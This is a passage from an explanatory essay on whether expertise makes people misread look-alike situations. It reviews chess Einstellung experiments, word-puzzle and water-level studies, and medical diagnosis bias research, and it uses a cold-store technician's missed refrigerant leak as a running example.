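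Other experts did not expect this result. Twelve players, most of them around Master strength, looked at both solutions to the smothered-mate position, and one told the researchers to find a harder problem. The group guessed that 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters would find the short solution, but the actual figures were 18% and zero.

The same results also show that skill protects people. Among the experts, a rating 100 points lower cut the odds of finding the short mate by a factor of 3.67, and the odds of finding the best move in the second experiment by a factor of 1.82. The researchers also gave the two-solution positions to some players below Candidate Master level, who all missed the short mate and did far worse than the Candidate Masters on the later positions. So an average player can match a Candidate Master only if the tempting solution is present for the Candidate Master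 and absent for the average player. When both face the same position, the Candidate Master does at least as well.

In the second experiment, the top group saw the best move immediately 50% of the time, compared with 25% for Masters and 9% for Candidate Masters. Stronger players were also more likely to find the move later if they missed it at first. On three of the positions, the top group did so in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

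Bilalić and colleagues attribute both to knowledge. Someone who has met the rare pattern more often, and remembers the small details that go with it, recalls it more easily. If they are right, "flexibility" depends partly on having seen the exception before, and it may not carry over to a case that nobody has seen. In their third experiment, they tried to even out this advantage. Twelve specialists in one opening first solved a position in which a standard plan works, then one in which a bishop on a different square spoils it. In the third position, the bishop was still on the bad square, but a knight had also moved, so the plan worked again. Four of the five Grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did.

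Most of those who failed had thought of the plan and dropped it. They had learned an exception to a rule, and it misled them when it no longer applied. Similarly, if the technician in the cold store learns to check the pipes whenever the lamp is dark, she may one day check them when a door is open. The Grandmasters' success suggests that something besides memory for the pattern helps, most likely better judgment of the position, but the evidence comes from one problem and a dozen people.

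### Looking for an alternative in the wrong place

The players who missed the short mate all noticed the smothered mate first and then said they were looking for something shorter, so the researchers recorded where players looked. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report that players who said they were searching for a better solution kept looking at the parts of the board relevant to the one they had already found.

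Their later review, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describes how one group of Candidate Masters saw the position with both mates and another saw the control position. Some squares matter only for the smothered mate, such as the one where the knight lands, and others only for the short mate, such as the one the queen has to reach. The researchers measured the share of time players spent looking at each set of squares, from the first ten seconds to the last five.

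In the position with both mates, players kept looking back at the smothered-mate squares until they answered, and spent little time on the squares for the short mate. None found that mate. In the control position, players at first divided their attention about equally between the two sets of squares. All of them found the solution, and their eyes settled on the squares it needed shortly before they announced it.

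In the diffusion model, evidence arrives at a rate that does not depend on which answer is ahead. The chess players, however, chose where to look, and their first idea influenced that choice. A player can therefore search sincerely, find nothing and become surer of the first idea without having examined the squares that would have counted against it. The technician did something similar during her forty minutes, when she watched the temperature and never looked at the lamp.

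A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the players may not have searched long enough. In the first experiment, those who failed to find the short mate looked for it for only eight or nine seconds before settling for the smothered mate. When the Candidate Masters later saw the control position, they needed two minutes on average to find the same three moves. Stopping early because one already has a good answer resembles premature closure in medical diagnosis, in which a doctor accepts an early explanation and gives less attention to what comes after it.

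Bilalić and colleagues argue that effort doesn't explain why some players succeeded, because those players searched no longer than the ones who failed. This shows that the stronger players didn't succeed by persisting longer, but the weaker players might still have succeeded if they had kept searching.

A later finding is harder to explain by early stopping. Experts who went straight to the control position solved it in 37 seconds. Equally skilled experts who had first failed on the two-solution position took 78 seconds, although they already knew where nearly every piece stood. The smothered mate was impossible in the control position, so they had no good answer to make them stop searching, but having thought of that mate earlier still slowed them down. The players probably both looked in the wrong places and stopped before they had looked elsewhere.

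### When the familiar move is a blunder

In most of these positions the familiar solution was good, but in a look-alike case it usually does harm. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared the two situations. They recorded the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices (active club players without a rating) as they took up to three minutes to choose White's best move. Four positions, mixed in with eight ordinary ones, seemed to offer a well-known checkmate in one corner of the board, but a black defender prevented it and the best move was elsewhere.

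In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. In the other three, the familiar-looking move was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder provides feedback. A player who thinks the move through sees Black's reply and knows to look for another move, whereas a move that is good but not the best shows no fault until the player compares it with the best one. In the cold store, a leak and a defrost both warm the store in the same way, so silencing the alarm would have looked right for at least twenty minutes, however harmful it was. Whether people drop a familiar response seems to depend on whether they can see the harm in time rather than on how great the harm is.

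One position from the earlier chess experiments fits this reading. The familiar move there led to a forced loss, rather than just missing a better move. Every player noticed the familiar move first. Only 13% of the Candidate Masters found the best move, their lowest score on any of the four harder positions, compared with 67% of Masters and 75% of the top group. So players do not always abandon a familiar move when it is bad, because they also have to be good enough to see why it is bad.

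Experts looked at the misleading feature, the tempting corner, sooner than novices did, first looking there after 0.41 seconds compared with 0.72, averaged over the four positions. But among players who chose the good-but-not-best move, experts and novices were equally slow to shift their attention away from the corner. Both groups kept looking at it throughout, while the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away. When asked afterwards, four of the eight novices and two of the eight experts who had chosen the tempting move had not ruled out that it was checkmate.

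The equal scores of eight out of 17 should be treated cautiously because they come from a single position, and with groups this small a true difference of 30 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Looking time is also an imperfect measure of what someone is thinking. Sheridan and Reingold found that players who had chosen the best move kept glancing back at the corner, apparently to plan how the move would affect the pieces there. They therefore also counted separate visits, since many short looks suggest planning and a few long ones suggest that the player is stuck. The earlier eye-movement study relied on the share of looking time, so it may have overstated how stuck its players were.

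### When knowledge does harm

In chess, more skilled players did better than less skilled ones on the same position, or equally well. The clearest evidence that skill can make people do worse comes from word puzzles. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave 24 American students puzzles that asked for a word that forms a phrase with each of three given words. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

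Some of the puzzles were designed to mislead people who knew about baseball. One began with "plate" and "broken", which suggest "home", since home plate is where the batter stands. "Home" was correct if the last word was "rest", but if it was "shot", the answer was "glass", and anyone who had settled on "home" had to start again. The words appeared one at a time, so that people had several seconds to become fixed on the wrong answer.

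Wiley split the students into halves by their score on a baseball quiz. Both halves solved 50% of the neutral puzzles. On the misleading ones, the students who knew less about baseball solved 40% and those who knew more solved 15%. The more knowledgeable students also gave wrong answers related to baseball on 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the others, though with so few people that difference could be due to chance. Wiley later published three experiments of this kind in *Expertise as mental set* (1998).

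In this study, people with more knowledge did worse than people with less on identical problems, which never happened in the chess studies. But the more knowledgeable students did not rush. They averaged 31 seconds on the misleading puzzles, compared with 23 for the others, though this difference may also be due to chance. They were hardly experts, since 15 correct answers out of 45 on the quiz were enough to place a student in the more knowledgeable half.

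Bilalić and colleagues object that knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles. Wiley designed the misleading items so that baseball knowledge would suggest a wrong answer, and that knowledge gave no advantage on the items where it suggested the right one (38% against 40%). In a real job, the knowledge that misleads people on a rare case also helps them on common ones, and it often includes what they need to tell the two apart. Wiley's result shows that knowledge can bring a wrong answer to mind and keep it there, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen to people working in their own field.

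Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected how the game looked, and others altered its deeper structure. As Bilalić and colleagues summarise the results, changes to the game's appearance hurt the novices more, while the experts had more trouble with the structural changes. A plausible reason is that experts plan around the game's structure, so changing it disrupts more of what they do.

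The experts lost more than the novices when the game was altered, but they still played it better. Similarly, a player who fell from 90 points to 70 would lose more than one who fell from 50 to 45, but would still be well ahead. Bilalić and colleagues add that a game with new rules is a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. That is a fair point about expertise, but it makes the bridge study more relevant to workplaces where the equipment changes and people keep their old habits.

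A third example has not held up. In 1995, Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt asked people to draw the surface of the water in a tilted glass. The surface stays horizontal, but many people draw it tilting with the glass. Waitresses and bartenders in Munich made larger errors than people in other jobs, and Hecht and Proffitt suggested that years of trying not to spill had taught them to judge the liquid against the rim. Two years later, Ross Vasta and colleagues compared groups better matched for age, education and gender, and found that waitresses and bartenders made smaller errors. Both studies had only about 20 people in each group.

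Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, repeated the Munich study with 407 people in Germany, including servers and bartenders at the Oktoberfest. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. The experienced group's lines were off by 9.2 degrees on average, compared with 9.5 for the inexperienced group, and 59% of the experienced group drew the surface correctly, compared with 51% of the inexperienced group. The difference was small and not statistically significant, and the original study would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of that size. The groups were not perfectly matched, since most of the inexperienced people were students and they were seven years younger on average. Even so, the result undermines one of the best-known cases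 of experience making people worse at a related task.

### Cognitive entrenchment

Erik Dane, who studies management, turned the general worry into a theory in a 2010 article, *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*. Dane used the term "cognitive entrenchment" for high stability in a person's schemas, the organised knowledge they apply to situations in their field. *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment*, a paper on learning, quotes Dane's suggestion that this stability comes partly from how often experts use their schemas. The technician, for example, has used her defrost schema over 4,000 times.

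In Dane's theory, entrenchment also depends on the environment experts work in and where they direct their attention, so they can avoid it. This makes the theory more plausible than a simple trade-off between skill and flexibility, but harder to test, because an inflexible expert and a flexible one can both fit it. The article proposes an explanation but does not report an experiment that measures entrenchment.

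Some of the evidence behind the idea has also weakened. Tenney and colleagues name Dane's article among several that cite the Munich water-level study without mentioning the contrary result from 1997. The chess experiments challenge the idea more directly, because grandmasters, who have presumably used their schemas more than anyone else, were the least likely to get stuck. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is to gain more expertise.

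That conclusion may not extend to repetitive work. Bilalić and colleagues acknowledge that chess may be a poor place to look for inflexible experts, because after the opening moves players keep meeting positions they have never seen in exactly that form. Strong players have therefore practised telling similar positions apart, and they find out quickly when they get it wrong. The technician's nights are nearly all the same, so if the environment matters as Dane proposes, the chess results could understate how rigid people become in jobs like hers.

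In reply, Bilalić and colleagues point to skills that look automatic but remain under control. Skilled typists stop within a couple of keystrokes of discovering an error, and expert table-tennis players can adjust the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. These examples are about what people do after they notice something is wrong, but the difficulty in expert misrecognition is noticing it.

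In a study of Australian bushfires by Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner (2000), experienced firefighters predicted how a fire would spread, and made opposite predictions about similar fires when the context of the problem changed. One senior expert solved the case that confused the others. Bilalić and colleagues see this as the same pattern found in chess, where context sways ordinary experts but not the very best. One person is weak evidence that the best experts resist context, but the study does show that context can mislead experienced people in work they know well.

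### Which comparison each study makes

An expert may do far worse with a familiar solution in mind than without it, and still do better than any novice. So whether a study counts as evidence that experience does harm depends on whether it compares experts with novices or compares how experts do with and without a familiar solution in mind.

| Study | Comparison | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
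| Luchins | People with and without practice, same problem | Does practice with one method do harm? |
| Bilalić and colleagues, control positions | Experts with the familiar solution available and with it blocked | Does a familiar solution do harm? |
| Bilalić and colleagues, skill levels | Stronger and weaker players, same position | Do more skilled people go wrong more often? |
| Sheridan and Reingold | Experts and novices, same positions | Do experts go wrong more often, sooner or for longer? |
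| Wiley | People who know more and less about baseball, same puzzles | Does knowledge from another field do harm? |
| Frensch and Sternberg | Experts' and novices' losses after a rule change | Who loses more when the rules change? |
| Tenney and colleagues | People with and without job experience, same drawing task | Does job experience impair a related judgment? |

Combining the two chess comparisons shows how much the familiar solution reduced the share of players at each level who found the short mate in the smothered-mate position. It made no difference for average players, because none of them found the short mate even with the long one blocked. For Class A players, the reduction was about 63 percentage points, if they were like the weaker players who all missed the short mate when both were available. The reduction was 100 points for Candidate Masters, 82 for Masters, 50 for International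 Masters and zero for Grandmasters.

The harm that a familiar idea does to performance therefore rises with skill and then falls. It is greatest for players who know enough to find the better solution but do not find it easily. Someone who tested only beginners and Candidate Masters would conclude that skill makes people more vulnerable to a familiar idea, while someone who tested only Candidate Masters and Grandmasters would conclude the opposite.

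That point depends on the problem. On the easy fifth position of the second chess experiment, every expert found the best move even when the familiar one was available. The familiar move hindered the average players instead. All of them found the best move when the familiar one was blocked, but fewer than half did when it was available.

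## Do experienced doctors misdiagnose look-alike cases more often than junior ones?

Doctors see the same common diseases week after week, so their work resembles the cold-store technician's more than chess does. Researchers test them with written cases in which the disease resembles a more familiar one, or one the doctor has just seen, and count how often doctors diagnose the look-alike instead. In one experiment, a recently seen case misled the doctors with more training and helped those with less. Later experiments, most of which compared people further apart in experience, did not find the same result.

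### Two groups a year apart

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 36 residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty) at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. Half were in their first year of internal medicine and half in their second. The researchers were looking for availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. The experiment had three phases:

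1. The residents read six cases and judged the diagnosis given for each.
2. They diagnosed eight new cases on first impressions. Four of these resembled a case from the first phase but had a different diagnosis.
3. They diagnosed those four again using structured reflection, in which a doctor goes back through the findings, notes which ones support or contradict the first diagnosis, and does the same for the alternatives.

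For example, a resident who had just read about inflammatory bowel disease might see a patient with coeliac disease, which also causes lasting diarrhoea. The scores below are out of 4.

| Residents | Look-alike cases | Other cases | Look-alike cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 2.03 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 1.55 | 2.19 | 2.03 |

The second-years did worse on the look-alike cases than on the others, while the first-years did better. The second-years also gave a diagnosis twice as often if they had seen it in the first phase (1.44 times per resident, compared with 0.72). But the average score of all 36 residents was almost the same on both kinds of case, 1.79 and 1.81. The experiment therefore shows only that the effect of a recent similar case differed between first-years and second-years, not that such a case makes doctors in general less accurate.

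That difference is based on few answers, since each score in the first two columns summarises 72 answers (18 residents diagnosing four cases each). The second-years earned about 28 points out of 72 on the look-alike cases and 39 on the others. Their fall and the first-years' rise were both only just statistically significant (P = 0.03 and 0.046).

The evidence that second-years did worse than first-years on the same look-alike cases is weaker still. The gap was 0.48 points, and the published confidence intervals suggest that chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The evidence that second-years did better on the other cases, by 0.77 points, is stronger. So the contrast between the years is due at least as much to second-years doing better on the other cases as to their doing worse on the look-alike ones.

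The two groups were also only one year of residency apart, and everyone in the study was still in training. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as which wards they had recently worked on. Perhaps doctors early in training learn to recall a disease before they learn to rule it out, which would match the chess players who knew enough to be misled but not enough to recover. Comparing two neighbouring years can suggest this but not establish it, and it can't show how doctors with twenty years in practice would perform.

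Later summaries can make the finding look more general than it was. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede, 2024) lists it among experiments in which misleading information made residents less accurate, and reports a fall in accuracy from 55% to 39%. Those scores are for second-year residents only, and the fall would disappear if first-year residents were included.

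Reflection improved the scores of both first- and second-year residents and brought the second-years close to their score on the other cases. But the residents reflected only on the four look-alike cases, and always after a first attempt, so part of the gain may have come from trying the cases a second time. The first-years improved even though the recent case had not misled them, which suggests that reflection did more than undo a bias.

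### Attempts to repeat the result

Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues produced the bias without showing residents an earlier patient (*Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 2014). They had 38 residents read the Wikipedia article on either Legionnaires' disease or Q fever, and six hours later gave them cases that looked like one or the other. Accuracy was 56% on cases resembling the disease they had read about and 70% on the others. When the residents reflected on the cases resembling the disease they had read about, their accuracy rose to 71%. These results support the basic effect, but the researchers did not compare levels of experience.

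A larger study, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), used the Rotterdam procedure with 117 residents in their first to sixth year. It did not produce the bias, as having seen a similar case did not significantly change how often residents gave that case's diagnosis. The researchers did not analyse the results by year of training, and without an overall effect there was little to compare between years.

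Staal and colleagues also measured speed and confidence. Residents took an average of 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. In the four cases that showed some sign of bias, the 28 errors that matched the earlier case took 115 seconds, as long as correct answers, while other errors took 136. Residents' confidence averaged 54% for the matching errors, 63% for correct answers and 47% for other errors. The matching errors resemble the quick errors of the diffusion model, though residents were somewhat less confident in them than in correct answers. But there were few such errors, and the differences did not pass the researchers' strict test.

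Crowley, Legowski and colleagues (2012), in *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system*, compared more levels of training. Their 71 participants were junior residents, senior residents, and fellows or specialists in their first two years of practice. They all examined digital slides of skin diseases, in which two cases with the same diagnosis sometimes came just before a third with a different one. The typical participant gave the third case the diagnosis of the previous two in 20% of these sequences, whatever their level of training. Crowley and colleagues note that they could not have seen a difference between first- and second-year residents because they had grouped them together.

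Another error did become more common with training. The software logged this error when a participant named a possible diagnosis and accepted it without recording any further findings, and the answer was wrong or incomplete. It occurred in 14% of the typical junior resident's cases, 27% of the typical senior resident's, and 30% for the most experienced group. It looks like premature closure, but the software captured only the findings that participants recorded, and the more practised ones may have checked some without recording them. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups (39%, 34% and 39%), so the habit did not clearly make the more experienced pathologists less accurate.

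In *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2020) tested 32 medical students and slightly larger groups of emergency residents and fully qualified staff physicians. Each test case had five findings that pointed to one disease and five that pointed to another, such as a heart attack and a tear in the wall of the aorta. Participants had first seen clear examples of one disease from most of these pairs. If those examples had swayed them, they should have named, more than half the time, the disease they had just seen, but they did not.

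The recent case also made students more likely to name one of the two plausible diseases. They did so 73% of the time without a related case and 84% to 94% of the time with one. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that seeing one disease reminded students of the other too, which might also explain why the first-years in Rotterdam did better after a similar case. Residents and staff named a plausible disease 98% of the time with or without a related case, so they had almost no room to improve. The design is also a poor test of expert misrecognition, because the evidence supported both answers equally and neither counted as a mistake.

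### Wider gaps in experience

Apart from the studies of pathologists and emergency doctors, these experiments either used participants with similar experience or did not analyse its effect. *Seeing isn't necessarily believing* (Fawver, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared more and less experienced radiologists. The 21 radiologists reported on 16 sets of bone and joint images while wearing eye trackers. In some cases, the researchers had replaced the patient's history with one that pointed away from the correct diagnosis.

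The misleading histories reduced accuracy by about 40% in both groups, though with only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how much each group was misled. The experienced radiologists still did better overall. This resembles the chess results, where a tempting familiar solution hurt strong players but rarely made them worse than weaker ones. In most of the errors, the radiologist had looked at the abnormality for more than a second and still misdiagnosed it, whereas the chess players who missed the short mate had spent little time on the squares that mattered. An expert can therefore look directly at a distinguishing feature and still not correct the mistake.

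In two other experiments, people with more training did neither better nor worse than those with less. Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, gave four cases to 25 students, 25 residents and 25 faculty physicians. In each case, the first four rounds of information pointed towards a narrowing set of diagnoses, and later rounds contradicted it. The three groups were about equally accurate. All four cases were misleading, so the experiment can't show whether faculty are more accurate on ordinary cases and lose that advantage on misleading ones. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, tested 124 people, from students to practising physicians, with scenarios that included someone else's earlier estimate. Participants' answers shifted towards that estimate about as much at every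 level of training, and shifted more when it came from someone with greater expertise.

Eva and Cunnington (2006) found evidence that experience may do harm. They varied the order in which physicians received the findings of a case, and physicians over 60 gave more weight to the early findings than younger ones did. Long practice could explain this, if decades of correct first impressions teach a doctor to trust them. But the older physicians' memories had also aged, and they had trained in a different era. These explanations can't be separated in this study, because almost everyone with forty years in medicine is over 60.

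Doctors sometimes give more weight to the information they receive last. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), physicians estimated how likely it was that a patient had a brain tumour or a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. The patient had once had lung cancer, which can spread to the brain. Physicians thought an ischaemic attack less likely when they learned this at the end than when they learned it at the beginning. The effect appeared in both more and less experienced physicians.

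### A distracting finding, early or late

An early clue might mislead doctors by making them stop examining the rest of the case too soon. In *The influence of context on diagnostic reasoning*, Schmidt, Norman and colleagues reviewed 43 experiments and proposed that the first diagnosis to come to mind strongly affects how doctors gather and interpret later findings. They also called for direct tests of such explanations, because the experiments had mostly measured only whether the final diagnosis was right.

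In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to observe premature closure by timing people's reading. They expected people to read the rest of a case faster if an early clue had led them to settle on a diagnosis, and more slowly if it had left them torn between two.

The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. One case described a 45-year-old lawyer with abdominal pain who drank heavily. He had swollen ankles, a liver with an irregular surface, and clusters of small blood vessels on his chest, all consistent with his true diagnosis, cirrhosis. He had also had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier, a striking but misleading finding that suggested the cancer had returned.

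Each case had three versions, with the distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or absent. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and a computer timed each one. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room and work as fast as possible without sacrificing accuracy, and that first impressions are often correct.

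The table also includes the scores that Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede report for 72 residents in a 2014 experiment with the same kind of distracting finding. Al Essa and colleagues took their cases from this earlier research.

| Measure | No distracting finding | Finding early | Finding late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' accuracy | 27% | 11% | 17% |
| Students who gave the distracting diagnosis | 13% | 33% | 30% |
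| Students' reading time, seconds per word | 0.490 | 0.436 | 0.463 |
| Residents' accuracy (2014) | 54% | 39% | 44% |

A distracting finding made students less accurate wherever it appeared in the case, and more than doubled how often they gave the diagnosis it suggested. Only an early finding significantly shortened their reading time, which would cut a 150-word case from 74 seconds to 65. The reduction was largest for the physical examination, which students read about 16% faster. That screen contained some of the evidence against the distracting diagnosis, such as the lawyer's irregular liver.

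Al Essa and colleagues see this as premature closure, and it is more direct evidence of that than a wrong final answer. But the difference between early and late findings is less clear than "only the early finding" suggests. The reading time with a late finding is exactly halfway between the other two, and the difference in accuracy between early and late findings could easily be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may also have encouraged students to stop early. The students were novices who got most cases wrong even without a distracting finding, so the experiment cannot show how experience changes the effect.

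The students and residents can be compared only roughly, because they worked in different countries and took part in different experiments. An early distracting finding reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points in both groups, which was more than half of the students' correct answers but just over a quarter of the residents'. The residents were therefore as vulnerable as the students in percentage points, but less vulnerable in proportion to their correct answers. Even with the same kind of distracting finding, they got more than three times as many cases right as the students.

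### When the distraction is also evidence

In *The stories the data can tell*, Geoffrey Norman (2026) questions whether the students were biased at all. He points out that the students, unlike the researchers, don't know the finding is a distraction. To them, the lawyer's past prostate cancer is one more fact about the patient, and cancer can return. A perfect reasoner using Bayes' rule would also raise the probability of the wrong diagnosis. Norman reports that when he used AI to model such a reasoner on the cirrhosis case, the probability did rise.

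This accounts well for the main result, which was that students gave the distracting diagnosis far more often when the finding was present. It cannot explain an effect of order, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever finding comes first. Norman accepts this limitation and considers the difference between early and late findings small. The faster reading after an early finding also needs another explanation. Perhaps the students thought they had the answer and saw little reason to keep reading carefully, which is close to what Al Essa and colleagues mean by premature closure.

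Norman's argument also doesn't establish how far the students should have shifted. They had to name a single disease, so the old cancer should have changed their answer only if it outweighed everything that pointed to cirrhosis. It probably wouldn't for a doctor who knows what an irregular liver and clusters of blood vessels on the chest mean, but it could for a student who doesn't, because those findings would carry little weight. The old cancer could therefore mislead someone who reasons perfectly but knows little medicine.

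The argument works less well for the Rotterdam experiment. An earlier patient's disease is usually no evidence about the next patient's, except during an outbreak, and having read a Wikipedia article about a disease is no evidence that the next patient has it. Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede also gave the cases to two ChatGPT models, both now old. The accuracy of the better one, ChatGPT 4.0, fell from 58% to 25% when a distracting finding appeared early in the case, and to 34% when it appeared late. Seeing a look-alike patient beforehand did not change either model's accuracy, although it had misled the second-year residents.

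Norman objects more broadly to explaining errors by naming a bias. Al Essa and colleagues favour premature closure, but allow that the students may have kept reading mainly to confirm their first idea, which psychologists call confirmation bias. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a commentary on another experiment, similarly argues that people who stick with a suggested diagnosis may be holding on to it as a starting point or looking for evidence to support it, and that their final answer doesn't show which.

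Norman adds that reviewers often disagree about which biases a case shows, and that there is little evidence that teaching doctors to recognise biases reduces their errors. These points give reason to doubt that bias labels are useful, but they don't show that every error was a reasonable response to the evidence.

### Missing knowledge of the discriminating cue

Like Norman, Al Essa and colleagues think people are vulnerable to misleading information because they lack knowledge, especially of the findings that tell look-alike diseases apart. Mamede, who worked on both studies, had earlier leaned toward flawed reasoning as the explanation. According to Health Imaging's *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy*, a news report on the 2010 experiment, she and her colleagues took its results as further evidence of flawed reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge.

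Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, then measured that knowledge directly. Sixty-two residents first judged the diagnoses of some cases, then diagnosed eight new ones, half of which resembled a case they had just seen. They then took a medical knowledge test that showed 24 findings for each disease, one at a time, and gave them up to two seconds to decide whether each finding belonged to the disease. The researchers split the residents in half by their scores on the findings that distinguish the disease from its usual alternatives.

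After seeing a similar case, residents in the less knowledgeable half wrongly repeated that case's diagnosis in an average of 0.97 out of four cases, compared with 0.35 for the more knowledgeable half. Without a similar case, the averages were 0.61 and 0.52, too close to show a difference between the groups. Both groups had a little over three years in practice and reported similar experience with the diseases, so years in practice could not explain why they differed after a similar case. They also took about the same time, so the more knowledgeable residents did not make fewer of these errors simply by thinking for longer.

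As in the study by Staal and colleagues, a recent case did not increase these errors overall. Errors rose in one half of the group and fell in the other, although neither change was statistically significant. This may be one reason the effect appears in some experiments and not others, since a group's average depends on how many of its members know the cues that distinguish the look-alike conditions.

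In a second experiment, reported in *Role of knowledge and reasoning processes as predictors of resident physicians' susceptibility*, Mamede, Zandbergen and colleagues (2024) tested the knowledge of 68 residents and, a week later, gave them six cases, three of which had an early distracting finding. The more knowledgeable residents gave the diagnosis suggested by the distracting finding less often, but did no better on the cases without one. If they had simply been better diagnosticians, we would expect them to do better on those cases too.

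All the residents spent longer on the cases with a distracting finding and were less confident in their answers, whereas the students in the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues read faster. One possible reason is that residents know enough to notice that something doesn't fit, while students may not. The students may also have read faster because they were told to hurry. An early misleading clue does not always make people rush. The less knowledgeable residents made more errors than the others, even though they took as long and were just as confident.

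These two experiments compared doctors who already differed in knowledge, so some other difference between them could explain the results. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence. In this randomised trial, teaching residents the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases made them less prone to the bias a week later.

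If doctors misdiagnose look-alike cases mainly because they don't know which findings distinguish the diseases, experience should protect them only as far as it teaches them those findings. Thousands of uneventful defrosts similarly did little to protect the technician. But all the participants in these experiments on knowledge were residents, so a habit that takes decades to form could still add to the risk. Researchers could test this by giving the same look-alike cases to doctors with three years in practice and doctors with thirty, matched on their knowledge of the distinguishing findings. If the more experienced doctors still made more errors, missing knowledge could not be the whole explanation.

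## Why do people keep to a wrong reading as contrary evidence arrives?

The doctors in those experiments saw a whole case within a few minutes and then gave an answer. In many jobs the evidence keeps coming after the first answer, so a person has repeated chances to change it. The technician had forty minutes, and she might have kept to a defrost for a different reason than the one that first made her think of it.

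Fixation or plan continuation could keep her there. A fixated person has not revised their reading, whereas someone who carries on with a plan may well know that something has changed. An observer sees the same thing in both cases, which is someone carrying on. Three versions of the technician at half past two show the difference:

- **Fixation.** She still thinks the alarm was a defrost.
- **Plan continuation, with conditions misjudged.** She realises that the cooling has failed but thinks the stock will keep for three hours, when it will keep for one. She finishes her paperwork first.
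- **Plan continuation, with the risk accepted.** She knows the stock may spoil within the hour and finishes the paperwork anyway, because a lorry is waiting for it.

In the first two versions, she mistakes the situation for a more familiar or harmless one, so both can be expert misrecognition. In the third, she reads the situation correctly but makes a bad choice.

### Forms of fixation

Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied how people run complex systems, described three forms of fixation in 1990. In "this and nothing else", a person holds on to one explanation, as the technician did. In "everything but that", they consider several explanations but never the right one. The technician might have suspected the door seal, then the thermometer, then the fan. In "everything is fine", they dismiss the signs of trouble, for instance by deciding the display is faulty.

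The second form is easy to overlook because a person who keeps producing new ideas doesn't seem stuck. In slides from the Human Factors Group of Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society, James Reason lists a similar pair of habits among the mistakes people make when they have no ready rule to apply. He calls them "vagabonding", or flitting from one issue to the next, and "encysting", or lingering over a single detail.

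Jenny Rudolph, who studies how people handle crises, saw four patterns when anaesthesia residents had to work out why a simulated patient had become hard to ventilate. Fixated residents kept to one diagnosis. Wandering residents named many diagnoses but did not test them properly, and stalled residents produced hardly any. Adaptive residents chose a likely diagnosis, tested it by treating the patient, and dropped it if the treatment failed. This let them commit to a diagnosis early, as an expert does, and still recover if it was wrong.

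### Explaining away one clue at a time

A person can notice every contrary clue and still keep to a wrong reading if they find a separate excuse for each one. Suppose the technician again starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on a leak, then notices three clues. Each clue appears in every leak, but also in one defrost in ten for some harmless reason. The last two columns give the odds of a leak if she judges each clue by itself and if she combines them.

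| Time | Clue | Her explanation | Judged alone | Added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30 | The store is not cooling | The humid day caused thick ice | 1 to 100 | 1 to 100 |
| 2:35 | The refrigerant pressure reads low | That gauge often sticks | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| 2:40 | The oil level reads low | The last engineer underfilled it | 1 to 100 | 1 to 1 |

Each excuse is reasonable by itself. After the first clue, a defrost is still about 99% likely. Her mistake is to judge each new clue from the original odds, ignoring the earlier clues. She can therefore still be 99% sure after the third clue, when the three together have made a defrost only 50% likely.

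All three excuses also have to be true at once, and if they are unrelated, that happens in only one defrost in 1,000. She has known 4,000 defrosts, so that makes four, the same as the number of leaks she has known. This is the double counting described earlier, repeated with every clue.

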